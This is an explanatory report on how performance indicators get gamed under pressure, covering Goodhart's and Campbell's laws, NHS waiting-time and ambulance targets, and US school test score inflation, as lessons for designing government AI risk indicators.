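# Designing AI risk indicators for government oversight without inducing metric fixation

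## Indicators, targets and how pressure distorts them

An indicator is a number or rating that stands for something nobody can observe directly, such as the quality of a hospital or the risk from artificial intelligence (AI). Companies, researchers and legislators now offer governments three kinds of AI risk indicator. Incident counts record how often AI systems have caused harm or come close to it. Capability measures, such as test scores or pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training), record what a model can do. Internal company measures cover what outsiders cannot see, in particular the share of AI development work that AI systems now do.

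Past accuracy is not enough reason for a government to rely on an indicator. People change what they do once their careers, budgets or permissions depend on a number, so one that used to track what it was meant to measure can stop doing so. Public agencies have learned this mostly from indicators that failed after they came to rely on them.

A target is a level of an indicator that someone is rewarded for reaching or punished for missing. A threshold is a level that triggers a fixed response, such as an inspection or a limit on training. Gaming means improving the reported number without improving what it stands for, as when a tax office closes difficult files unread to raise its count of closed cases. Displacement means moving effort from unmeasured work to measured work, as when the same office moves staff from fraud investigations to simple files. It needs no dishonesty. Metric fixation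 means treating the number as the goal and letting it replace judgment about what it stands for.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the 1970s central banks tried to steer their economies by targeting the growth of the money supply, whose link with the rest of the economy had looked steady in past data. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 would have weakened such links anyway. But the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's Law* (2018) that he was struck by how the links broke down worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked, as a passing joke, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

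Most people know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," a paraphrase that David Manheim credits to Marilyn Strathern in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020). Goodhart's own version is narrower and concerns using the link between a number and something else for control. It does not imply that merely observing a number makes it unreliable.

An indicator's accuracy on past data is weak evidence that it will work once people know they are being monitored. The English family doctor Harold Shipman killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A public inquiry later recommended a method of monitoring deaths that, when applied to the old records, would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood (2006) argue in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that it would probably not have caught him at the time. If Shipman had known about the monitoring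 and its threshold, he would likely have kept his count below it.

Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, reached a broader version at about the same time, in a 1976 paper reprinted as Campbell (2011). His law is that the more a society uses an indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

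Police clearance rates, the share of crimes a force solves, illustrate both. Under pressure to raise the rate, some American forces failed to record complaints, or put off recording them until they had solved the case, which corrupted the figure. The pressure also corrupted justice. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, whose fieldwork Campbell drew on, believed many of those confessions were false.

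Another of Campbell's cases is Chicago, where people trusted the census but not the vote count, even though the voting had elaborate precautions and the census had hardly any. He thought they were right, because jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. On this view, an outsider can judge a number's reliability better from the stakes attached to it than from the safeguards around it. Campbell also conceded that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. It shows that indicators become corrupted in many settings, but not how often or how badly.

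An indicator can mislead a regulator even if nobody changes their behavior in response to it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) starts with the simplest case, in which a measure equals the true quantity plus random error. Suppose a regulator scores a hundred companies on safety, and true safety and the errors follow bell curves of equal width. A company that scores 20 points above the average is then, on average, only 10 points above it in true safety. This happens with any inexact measure, because selecting high scores also favors companies whose errors raised their scores.

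Manheim and Garrabrant add that the link between an indicator and its target may hold over the ordinary range and fail at the extremes, as when a wind gauge gives wrong readings in winds stronger than it was designed for. A regulator can also break the link by acting on it, just as a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking weakens the connection between their scores on two different tests. Manipulation by someone with their own aims is a further problem, and the closest to what Campbell had in mind.

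### Metric fixation

The historian Jerry Muller attributes organisations' repeated trouble with these familiar effects to a set of beliefs he calls metric fixation. Muller (2018) describes it as the belief that standardised numbers can and should replace judgment based on experience, combined with the belief that rewards and penalties tied to those numbers are the best way to motivate people. In his book *The Tyranny of Metrics*, quoted in strategy+business' *How to Cure a Bad Case of Metric Fixation*, he reserves the term for the persistence of such beliefs "despite their unintended negative consequences". By this definition, managers who use numbers, even a great many, have metric fixation only if they keep trusting them after the gaming has come to light.

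Some of the harm Muller describes involves no gaming. The intelligence analysts who located Osama bin Laden worked on the problem for years, and Muller points out that a productivity measure would have put their output at zero in every month but the last. The example is neat, but it was picked because it ended well. Undark's critical review, *Measure for Measure* (2018), criticizes parts of the book for relying too heavily on anecdotes and finds the closing checklist for deciding whether and how to use metrics the most valuable part. Muller would keep measurement, but he argues that people need judgment to decide what to measure, how to read the result and whether to attach a reward.

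### Three ways to game a target

Christopher Hood, a political scientist at Oxford, sorted the gaming of targets into three types that students of the Soviet economy had already documented.

Ratchet effects arise when a controller bases next year's target on this year's result. Managers who expect to stay in the job then have a reason to achieve less than they could. Bevan and Hood quote a Soviet maxim that a wise director fulfils 105 per cent of the plan, but never 125 per cent.

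Threshold effects occur when units below a fixed target work to reach it and those above it let their performance slide, so that results cluster around the target. A limit meant as protection can have the same effect. Manheim gives the example of the legal maximum on airline crews' working hours. Airlines, which now had to track those hours, tried to bring crews as close to the maximum as they could, and some crews may have ended up working more than before the rule. A numerical limit on AI training could likewise lead some developers to do more training than they otherwise would.

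Output distortion means meeting the target at the expense of things that the target leaves out. In Campbell's account of Soviet industry, a nail factory whose target was total weight made only its largest nails, and one whose target was the number of nails made only its smallest. Weight and number had both been serviceable summaries of a factory's output before they became its goal. (Bevan and Hood count the neglect of unmeasured work as gaming even when it is honest, so their use of the word takes in part of what displacement means here.)

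Reducing one type of gaming can worsen another. Basing each unit's target on its past performance reduces crowding around a common target but strengthens the ratchet, while setting the same target for every unit weakens the ratchet but increases crowding. Gaming also tends to spread, because honest managers see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. In *Gaming in Targetworld*, Hood (2006) used documents and interviews with senior officials to examine the British government's targets. He found all three types of gaming, and found that central managers took reported gains at face value and had no coherent strategy against gaming.

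### Why honest staff drift towards the measured task

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard economic model of displacement in 1991. In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Rewarding the measured tasks shifts effort toward them and away from the others.

An agency has ten hours to split between inspecting sites and advising firms on how to avoid accidents. Its ministry can measure only the inspections. In either task, the first hour does 10 points of good, the second 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. The staff care about both the good they do and any bonus. With no bonus, they spend five hours on each task, because a sixth hour of inspection would add 5 points but lose the 6 points from the fifth hour of advice. This produces 80 points, the most possible in ten hours.

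Now the ministry introduces a bonus worth 4 points for each hour of inspection. To the staff, the sixth hour of inspection is suddenly worth 9 against the 6 they give up, and the seventh is worth 8 against 7. An eighth would bring 7 against 8, so they stop at seven. Inspection has risen from 40 points to 49, advice has fallen from 40 to 27, and the public is 4 points worse off. Larger bonuses push further in the same direction:

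| Bonus per hour of inspection | Hours on inspection | Hours on advice | Good done by inspection | Good done by advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 45 | 34 | 79 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 49 | 27 | 76 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 52 | 19 | 71 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 54 | 10 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 55 | 0 | 55 |

The ministry sees only the good done by inspection, which improves in every row. It does not see the loss to the public, which is (*r*/2)² points for a bonus of *r*. Because this loss grows with the square of the bonus, weak pressure does almost no harm in this example, but strong pressure is ruinous.

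The result depends on where the staff started. Suppose they had disliked inspections and valued each hour of them at 4 points less than the public did. With no bonus, they would have spent three hours inspecting and seven advising, for a total of 76. A bonus of 4 would then have brought them to the best split, and only a larger one would have done damage. So a target can help where people had neglected the measured task, but tightening it can then do harm. The ministry cannot tell from its own figures whether the target is helping or harming.

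Adding more indicators does not simply remove the distortion. Bevan and Hood summarise Holmström and Milgrom's finding as a choice between a few good signals and a larger set of poor ones, with serious distortion either way.

### Rewards, questions and public information

The pressure to distort an indicator depends on how it is used. The same number can be used to reward and punish people, to prompt questions, or to inform the public. In Muller's example, a police department uses crime reports to find out where the problems are and send patrol cars there, which gives officers little reason to falsify them. If officers' promotions depend on the same reports, some will stop recording crimes or record them as lesser ones.

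Publishing indicators to inform the public often puts more pressure on those being measured than using the indicators for diagnosis. Surgeons can learn from comparing their results in private, but Muller notes that when the results are public, and so affect reputation and income, some surgeons refuse riskier patients. Bevan and Hood count shame and glory among the rewards and penalties of a target regime, alongside bonuses and dismissal. A published league table of named companies puts pressure on them even if no law refers to it.

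Indicators designed for one purpose are also reused for others. England's phonics check for six-year-olds began as a way to find children at risk of reading difficulties and, on Manheim's account, soon became a way to grade teachers and schools. Campbell describes a similar change in the Vietnam War. The American military introduced the "body count" as a cautious, verifiable replacement for inflated estimates of enemy losses, then used it to judge individual battalions. Although the count was carefully defined, this new use gave soldiers a reason to kill in order to raise it.

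To help decide how a number can be used, Bevan and Hood distinguish dials from tin openers, terms they take from an earlier book by Neil Carter, Rudolf Klein and Patricia Day. A dial measures something well enough that a manager can act on the reading. A tin opener is an imperfect measure that raises false alarms and misses real problems, so the sensible response is to investigate. A hospital's crude death rate is a tin opener, since a high figure may mean bad care or sicker patients. So is a count of AI incidents, which can rise because of more harm, more use or better reporting. Metric fixation often amounts to treating tin openers like these as dials. Dials are scarce, and some important things have no usable data at all.

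Even an indicator that measures performance directly has limits once a target is attached to it. Bevan and Hood point out that when a unit reports meeting its target, a controller who does not know how honest the unit is cannot distinguish four situations. The unit may be performing well in all its work. It may have done well on the measured work by neglecting the rest. It may have met the letter of the target but defeated its purpose. Or it may have missed the target and altered the data.

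### Building gaming into the design

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) collects the available countermeasures and their drawbacks. The easiest is to imagine how people would game a metric and fix it before launch. Others make the measure less predictable. Examiners hide the questions, and an evaluator can set the weights at random or fix them only after the work is done. Bevan and Hood also favour some unpredictability, and compare it to speed cameras whose locations drivers know without knowing which are switched on. But secrecy becomes less effective as people work out what counts, and random or late rules look unfair, which is a more serious objection for a public authority than for a private firm.

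Adding measures helps if they cover neglected work. If a school's score is half reading and half arithmetic, the school has a reason to neglect science and art, and even a rough measure of those subjects weakens that reason. Adding measures doesn't help if people can cheat on all of them in the same way. Manheim also recommends combining measures with human judgment, rewarding adequate performance instead of the highest, and sometimes not measuring at all. Most of this advice comes from reasoning about examples, not from trials, so it has to be checked against the record of real agencies.

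For any such record, whether it concerns ambulances, air quality or AI models, it is worth asking who collects the number, what depends on it, how it is checked, and how it is changed.

It matters who collects the data, because a body that reports on itself can alter the figures without anyone noticing. In the police forces Campbell described, only the police held a record of citizens' complaints. Schuster's *Performance, not theatre* advises governments to avoid making the people under evaluation the only source of the data. The pressure to distort a figure depends on what the body could gain or lose by it, including reputation and future permissions as well as money.

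The best check is an audit measure, which is a second, independent measure of the same thing, with little at stake for the party being measured. Someone also has to want to know what the audit finds. Soviet supervisors were judged on the same figures as their factories and went along with the gaming, and Bevan and Hood suspected that English ministers preferred not to look for it. In Texarkana, where private contractors were paid for raising pupils' test scores, it took an outside evaluator to discover that they were teaching the answers to items on the final test.

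Manheim recommends reviewing metrics on fixed dates, because behaviour drifts even when the metric is good. But each revision means results can no longer be compared with those from earlier years, and it gives the people whose results are at stake another chance to argue for an easier measure.

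## Waiting-time and ambulance targets in the English health service

The National Health Service (NHS) treats patients free of charge, funded by general taxation, and rations non-urgent care largely by making people wait. In 1997 some patients still waited more than 18 months for hospital treatment. Ministers had usually responded to failing hospitals by giving them extra money. From 2000 the government in England instead tied managers' jobs and reputations to performance against a few targets. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which were just gaining control of their own health services, did not adopt this approach. Researchers can therefore use them as an unplanned control group to estimate what the English targets achieved, as well as how people cheated on them.

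### How the star ratings worked

The health ministry began with a short list of key targets. It set a maximum wait for non-urgent hospital treatment and cut it every year, from 18 months in March 2001 to six months by December 2005. Emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer patients within four hours. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes.

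Every NHS trust (the body that runs a group of hospitals or an ambulance service) then received an annual rating of zero to three stars. The key targets counted most, followed by a "balanced scorecard" of lesser indicators. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) gives the scoring for ambulance trusts in 2004–05. A trust that reached 65 per cent of category A calls in time received two penalty points. A trust that reached 64 per cent received six, which was enough to reduce its rating to zero stars.

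Newspapers and television carried the results. In 2001 the health secretary called the 12 hospital trusts with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Three years later *The Sun*, a tabloid with a circulation of over three million, named the chief executives of nine hospitals with no stars under a headline that began "You make us sick!" Nurses at one hospital with no stars asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they were in uniform. Trusts with three stars got more freedom from central control and could keep some of their surpluses.

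Bevan and Hood called the regime "targets and terror". They also noted that, from the start, much of the data came from the trusts under assessment and nobody audited it systematically.

### Hospital waits in England and Scotland

England and Scotland shared a health policy until 1999, and their waiting times had followed similar trends. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, subtracted the change in Scottish waits between 1997–99 and 2000–04 from the change in English waits over the same period, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally. On this measure, the targets cut the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait, which only a tenth of patients exceed, by 55 days.

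More than half of each gap came from waits lengthening in Scotland. The study's regression coefficients imply that the average wait fell by four or five days in England and rose by about eight in Scotland. At the 90th percentile, waits fell by 21 days in England and rose by 34 in Scotland. The headline figures therefore depend on assuming that English waits would otherwise have lengthened as Scottish ones did. That is plausible, since trends in Wales and Northern Ireland were similar to Scotland's. But the figures do not mean that English hospitals treated their longest-waiting patients two months sooner than before.

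The targets had most effect on very long waits, as ministers intended. In an earlier paper, *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, the same team (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) studied people still on the waiting list. Relative to Scotland, the share who had waited more than six months fell by about a fifth, and the share who had waited a year or more by nearly 60 per cent.

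English hospitals achieved this partly by admitting more non-urgent patients, 11 per cent more relative to Scotland. Within England, the hospitals with the most patients about to exceed the limit raised their admissions the most, which suggests that the targets caused the increase rather than some other difference between the two countries. Health budgets were also rising, but Propper and colleagues got much the same result when they allowed for spending.

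### Ambulances in the four countries

All four countries adopted the eight-minute ambulance target, but only England built it into a public ranking. English services also answered calls to which the ratings gave less weight or none, so there is a comparison inside England as well. Bevan and Hamblin counted how many of the 31 English services (32 in the first year) met each standard:

| Standard | Place in the star ratings | 2000–01 | 2002–03 | 2004–05 |
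|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target from 2002 | 3 | 17 | 26 |
| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Scorecard only, until late 2004 | 13 | 13 | 7 |
| 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ambulance services improved where missing a target could lower their star ratings, while their performance elsewhere stayed flat or declined. This pattern fits the displacement model, but we cannot tell from the figures whether crews moved from one kind of call to the other.

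The contrast was larger across the UK. England as a whole passed the 75 per cent target in 2003, while Wales and Scotland stayed below 60 per cent and Northern Ireland managed 51 per cent in 2005–06. When the Welsh service missed the target, its government lowered it to 65 per cent and then to 60, and the service missed those targets too. Wales spent more per head than rural English services did, so money does not explain the failure. Differences in definitions do not explain it either, because Welsh auditors checked a sample of 471,000 emergency calls and found that English rules would have put only 0.6 per cent more of them in category A. The Scottish and Northern Irish figures are weaker evidence because those countries had set later deadlines.

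Bevan and Hamblin believe that public shame drove the English improvement, though they concede that they cannot separate its effect from that of the threat of dismissal. Their best evidence for the effect of shame comes from Wisconsin, where Judith Hibbard and colleagues published a ranking of 24 hospitals, gave a second group of hospitals a private report and gave a third group nothing. The publicly ranked hospitals made significantly greater efforts to improve than either of the other groups. They had not lost patients and did not expect to, but their managers worried about the hospitals' reputations.

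### How a spike reveals gaming

The eight-minute target counted an ambulance that arrived after 7 minutes and 59 seconds as a success and one that arrived two seconds later as a failure. Nothing about traffic or illness makes eight minutes special, so if response times are recorded accurately, the number of calls should fall gradually as the times lengthen, with no jump at the limit.

Suppose a service answers 1,000 category A calls in a month. An analyst draws a smooth curve through the response times well away from eight minutes and reads off how many calls to expect in each minute:

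| Response time | Calls expected | Calls reported |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 370 | 370 |
| 5 to 6 | 120 | 120 |
| 6 to 7 | 110 | 110 |
| 7 to 8 | 100 | 150 |
| 8 to 9 | 90 | 40 |
| 9 to 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Over 10 | 130 | 130 |

The service reports that it reached 750 calls in time, exactly meeting its 75 per cent target, but the curve predicts 700. There are 50 extra calls just under the limit and 50 missing just above it, a pattern statisticians call bunching. The obvious explanation is that somebody moved 50 calls from above the limit to below it.

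The Commission for Health Improvement, then the NHS inspectorate, ran a similar test on the real data. Its inspectors had found staff at one service "correcting" times of over eight minutes to under eight. It then looked for a sharp break at eight minutes in the times from every English service. Where it found one, it fitted a line to the calls that took between seven and eight minutes, extended the line over the next minute and compared the prediction with the number recorded. About a third of services had altered their times. One service had a spike at every whole minute, but only because its staff wrote down many of the times by hand and rounded them.

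These corrections were too small to account for the whole improvement. The inspectorate estimated that even the most dramatic had raised a service's result by at most 6 per cent, while performance had improved by up to 20 per cent since 1999. But the estimate covers only gaming that leaves a spike at the limit. A service that started the clock a minute late on every call would shorten all its recorded times without creating a spike. Services also decided for themselves which calls belonged in category A, and the proportion ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. Bevan and Hamblin consider these loose definitions more troubling than the altered times. Staff at many trusts alleged that controllers put a call in category A only if they expected to reach it in time, though the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once.

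Hospitals could also improve their figures by altering their waiting lists. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, reported in 2001 that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their lists, three of them for about three years or more. The changes affected nearly 6,000 patient records. In some cases junior staff had followed incorrect procedures, while others looked like deliberate manipulation.

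A hospital could also shorten its list within the rules by removing patients or by suspending them as unfit or unavailable for treatment, which stopped the count of their waiting time. Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on a hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would exceed the limit unless it treated them within the quarter. For each extra percentage point, the average hospital admitted about 40 more patients per quarter, but it also removed 14 more from the list and suspended eight more. Some of these removals and suspensions may have been overdue tidying of the lists.

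In emergency departments, the share of patients who stayed more than four hours fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004. Some hospitals used crude methods to meet the four-hour target. Surveys of doctors reported that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the ministry was measuring. Some hospitals kept patients outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. A separate target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for anyone they admitted as an emergency, and Bevan and Hood record that hospitals counted trolleys in hallways as "beds".

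Recorded waits in emergency departments also spike at 240 minutes, the four-hour target. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found the spike in the records of 24.7 million visits between 2011 and 2013, but they argue that staff had not falsified the times. In 2011–12, 23 per cent of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points. If these hospitals had been falsifying times, a little more falsification would have spared them a fine of about $300 for each late patient, roughly twice what a hospital earned from an average visit. Admissions and costs also jumped just before four hours, so doctors were making different decisions as the limit approached. Gunal and Pidd (2009), in *Understanding Target-driven action in A&E performance using simulation*, simulated two departments working normally and compared the results with the actual waits. The differences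 showed how much special action staff took as patients neared the limit.

A spike is therefore good evidence that people are responding to a threshold. Other evidence is needed to tell whether they changed what they recorded or how they worked, and whether any change in how they worked was beneficial.

### Whether unmeasured care suffered

Bevan helped to develop the star ratings as a director of the inspectorate and later documented much of the gaming, but he still defends targets with penalties. He and Hamblin argue that little improved in the countries that set targets without penalties, and that managers are unlikely to take seriously a measure that nobody has a reason to game. *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a 2014 summary of his research by LSE, his own university, reports his view that a target succeeds only if it accurately measures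 something important and is hard to manipulate. The summary includes ambulance response times among its examples, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that a third of English services altered them.

His critics point to aspects of care that the star ratings did not measure. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, which is probably an undercount. Another study found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its intensive care for adults. The Office of Health Economics (OHE) describes an analysis of 161 English trusts in which shorter average waits were associated with higher readmission rates, perhaps because full hospitals sent some patients home too early.

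The national figures on deaths do not show a general decline in care. Propper and colleagues found that the rate of death within 30 days of admission fell further in England than in Scotland. The difference was a third of a percentage point, against an average death rate of 1.7 per cent. For heart attack patients it was 2.1 points, against an average of 15.8 per cent. English hospitals under more pressure from the targets did not have higher death rates than the others. This does not contradict the readmissions finding, since a patient can go home too soon, return and survive. The researchers admit that they could follow only patients whom hospitals had treated, so their measures of quality leave out anyone whom a hospital removed from its list and never treated.

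In *What has the 4-hour access standard achieved?*, the emergency physician Adrian Boyle notes that there was initially little published evidence on emergency departments and a lack of pilot sites. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, then studied all 155 English hospital trusts between 2003 and 2006, looking for reduced effort on unmeasured work and gaming of the measured waits. They found dramatic improvements in waiting times and no evidence of any of the predicted side effects.

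That is hard to reconcile with patients waiting in ambulances outside the door, unless such practices were too rare or too local to show in national data. Bevan and Hood's examples came mostly from inspections and surveys of doctors, which can establish that something happened but not how common it was. Kelman and Friedman's approach can detect a widespread practice but may miss isolated cases.

Gruber and colleagues provide the closest test of the effect on patients. Every hospital had the target, so they had no control group and used the spike instead. They estimated how waits would have been distributed without the limit by fitting a curve to visits shorter than three hours or longer than about six and a half. They did the same for admissions, costs and deaths, allowing for the fact that the limit had moved some slower cases into the hour before it. They attributed any remaining difference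 to the target.

The target shortened the visits of affected patients by 19 minutes, or 21 in the version Gruber and colleagues published in 2023. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted nearly five more patients in every hundred. The extra admissions look like gaming, because they brought no detectable increase in inpatient treatment and seem to have been a way to end the measured wait. They also helped to raise the cost to the government by about 5 per cent. Yet 14 per cent fewer of the affected patients died within 30 days, or about four fewer deaths per thousand. After a year the relative reduction was 3 per cent, mainly because many more patients had died by then regardless of the target.

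To find out why, the researchers compared groups of patients. Those with the most dangerous conditions had the largest cuts in waiting time and the largest falls in mortality, but their admissions rose no more than other patients' did. Ward occupancy affected how many patients doctors admitted but had no clear effect on deaths. Faster treatment, rather than extra admissions, therefore seems to have reduced mortality, although the researchers say in a VoxEU column that this part of the evidence is not causal.

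The mortality estimate depends on the assumption that the patients whom doctors hurried through before the limit were otherwise like those who stayed beyond it. The two groups were similar in age and in how many came by ambulance, but differed slightly in the share of women. However, doctors can see things that the data do not record, and if they hurried the healthier patients through, the method would overstate the number of lives saved. The study also cannot show the effect of introducing the regime, because it covers a period well after the star ratings had ended, when departments had already reorganised around the four-hour limit.

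Even so, the best available evidence is that the four-hour target did more good than harm to the patients it covered. The worst documented harm was to people a target did not cover, such as the eye patients who needed follow-up. That harm came to light because the hospital's staff had filled in incident forms, and data on emergency departments could not have revealed it.

### Audit, comparison and redesign

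Independent checks uncovered most of the known gaming, but they were irregular and did not reliably stop it. In 2002 the Audit Commission, which audited NHS spending in England, spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors in 19 and deliberate misreporting in three. In 2006, after whistle-blowers contacted the NHS counter-fraud service, an audit found that six of the 31 ambulance services had not recorded their response times accurately. Auditors then found that control room staff at the Wiltshire service had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The inspectorate had named Wiltshire among the worst offenders about three years earlier, and the service had changed its leadership at least twice since.

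The patient survey came closest to an audit measure, since patients had nothing to gain from their answers. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients had left within four hours, but only 77 per cent of surveyed patients said they had. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, so the gap does not measure cheating. The survey's trend is more useful than the gap. The share was only 69 per cent two years earlier, which suggests that waits had really shortened, even if the official figure was too high.

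Nearly all the evidence that the regime worked came from comparing England with other UK countries, because England had introduced it everywhere at once. These comparisons depended on statistics that governments were free to discontinue. After 2003 the Office for National Statistics stopped publishing hospital waiting times across the UK, and Bevan and Hamblin could find no official series on the eight-minute target for Scotland or Northern Ireland. Scotland also stopped serving as a control group when it began holding its own hospitals more strictly to targets. According to the LSE summary, it then caught up with England.

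A 2005 review of ambulance services decided that the clock should start when a call reached the control room, but it left the definition of a life-threatening call unclear. NHS England did not replace the eight-minute target until July 2017, after a trial covering more than 14 million calls. Under the old rules, a service could stop the clock by sending a motorcycle or car, even when the patient needed an ambulance to get to hospital. The new rules gave call handlers more time to work out what was wrong and sorted calls into four categories. For the most urgent category, they required services to respond within an average of seven minutes and to reach nine in ten patients within 15 minutes.

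Cutting a response time from 8 minutes 10 seconds to 7 minutes 59 once turned a failure into a success, but under an average it only takes 11 seconds off one call. Services can still bunch responses just under the 15-minute limit, and starting the clock late would improve the reported average as much as it did the old percentage.

The four-hour standard has lost much of its force. The government lowered the required share of patients from 98 per cent to 95 per cent in 2010. The 95 per cent standard formally remains, but England has not met it since 2015, and the NHS's working goal for March 2026 was 78 per cent.

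## School test scores checked against a second test

State test scores in American schools were easier to check than the waiting times English hospitals reported. A national test covered the same subjects as the state tests, whereas there was little except patients' memories to check the waiting times against.

In the 1990s several states began to reward or punish schools according to their pupils' scores. Kentucky promised teachers money for better results and threatened sanctions for poor ones, though Education Week reported in 1998 that the state's advisers were uneasy about both. In Texas pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and scores counted towards teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. According to Education Next's *What To Do About NCLB*, 44 states had some form of test-based accountability by 2002, when the No Child Left Behind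 Act made it national policy. The act required states to test pupils every year, rate schools on the results and intervene in those that did not improve enough.

### The national test as an audit measure

Congress separately requires a test called the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) explains why NAEP is a good check on state results. Its organisers draw a random sample of schools. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so together they cover far more of the subject than one pupil could in the time. Trained administrators give the test instead of the class teacher. No pupil, school or district receives a score, so nobody can attach a bonus or penalty to one.

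The Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) worked very differently. Teachers gave it to their own pupils, and the state published the questions after each round. The state wrote new questions every year, but they closely resembled the old ones in format and content.

Researchers compare gains on the two tests rather than score levels, because pupils may not try hard on a test that has no consequences for them. If they try equally little each time, the change in their scores is still informative.

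### Gains in Kentucky and Texas

In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared Kentucky's scores on its state test, KIRIS, with its NAEP scores. Fourth-grade reading scores on KIRIS rose sharply between 1992 and 1994, while NAEP showed no corresponding gain. In mathematics, Kentucky's NAEP scores rose about a quarter as much as its KIRIS scores, and no more than was typical of other states. Kentucky had based KIRIS partly on NAEP's framework, so the gap is harder to explain by differences in content. Teachers told Koretz, Barron and colleagues that the first gains in their schools owed much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills (*Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, 1996). Kentucky's education commissioner took "strong exception" when an expert panel that included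 Koretz called the gains exaggerated, according to Education Week (1995).

Gains on the Texas state test were so large that people called them the "Texas miracle". Klein and colleagues measured gains on this test and the second test in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores are spread, which makes tests with different scales comparable. For comparison, moving pupils from large to small classes in Tennessee raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25 standard deviations.

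Score inflation is the part of a rise in scores that does not reflect a rise in what pupils know. The usual estimate is the gain on the state test minus the gain on the audit test. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth graders in Texas gained 0.31 in reading on TAAS and 0.13 on NAEP:

0.31 − 0.13 = 0.18

Nearly three-fifths of the reported gain did not appear on the national test, NAEP. If scores follow a bell curve, the average white pupil of 1998 was ahead of 62 per cent of the white pupils of 1994 on the state test, TAAS, but ahead of only 55 per cent on NAEP. White pupils across the country had gained about 0.05 standard deviations, so Texas's policies might account for only 0.08 of the state's 0.13 gain on NAEP. The estimated inflation was larger for pupils of colour. They gained 0.15 on NAEP, about the same as or less than in the rest of the country, while the gains of black and Hispanic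 pupils on TAAS ran as high as 0.49.

The gap between black and white pupils in Texas also changed differently on the two tests. It shrank on TAAS but widened slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 the TAAS gap was about half the size of the NAEP gap. Some of the narrowing on TAAS may have come from the test being too easy, since strong pupils who already had nearly full marks could not improve much.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests tended to do well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88 (1 would be perfect agreement). But a school's average on the TAAS mathematics test had almost no relation to its average on another mathematics test (a correlation of 0.02). An official who used TAAS to find the weakest of these schools would have done little better than picking at random.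 The schools were not a representative sample, however, and the researchers were reluctant to generalise from them.

### Whether the tests measured different things

The subtraction counts any gain that does not appear on NAEP as inflation, which may be unfair. Texas wrote its test to match its own curriculum, while NAEP follows no single state's standards. Education Week (2008) reports that a critic named Carey attributed such gaps to a mismatch between the standards behind state and national tests. If pupils learned material that TAAS covered and NAEP did not, part of the 0.18 is learning.

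A rough calculation suggests how different the tests would have to be. Suppose a quarter of the TAAS reading test covered skills that NAEP doesn't cover, and white pupils gained 0.13 on the other three-quarters, as they did on NAEP. If the total is a weighted average, they would have needed to gain about 0.85 on the remaining quarter to reach 0.31. If half the test covered such skills, they would have needed to gain 0.49 on that half. A difference that large is hard to believe in fourth-grade reading, though it might be plausible in a subject like history, where syllabuses differ more.

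Koretz also argues that alignment does not protect a test from score inflation. A test is a small sample of a subject (TAAS had 40 reading questions), and its score is useful only if it represents performance on the rest of the subject. In Education Week (2008), he points out that scores will inflate if teachers neglect important material the test leaves out, even when all the questions are on the right material. Closer alignment can make inflation worse by making the test more predictable.

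An older experiment largely avoids the content problem because its second test was one the district had used before. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third graders in a large, poor urban district that had replaced one commercial test with another after 1986. The median school's mathematics score fell by about half a school year when the new test was introduced, then recovered. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again to 840 pupils in 36 schools, and the median school scored about four months of schooling lower than in 1986. Either the 1986 scores were inflated or pupils had since lost ground in skills the district used to test. After adjusting for the tests' different national norms, the researchers found that the schools' results on the old test were about six months behind their official 1990 results.

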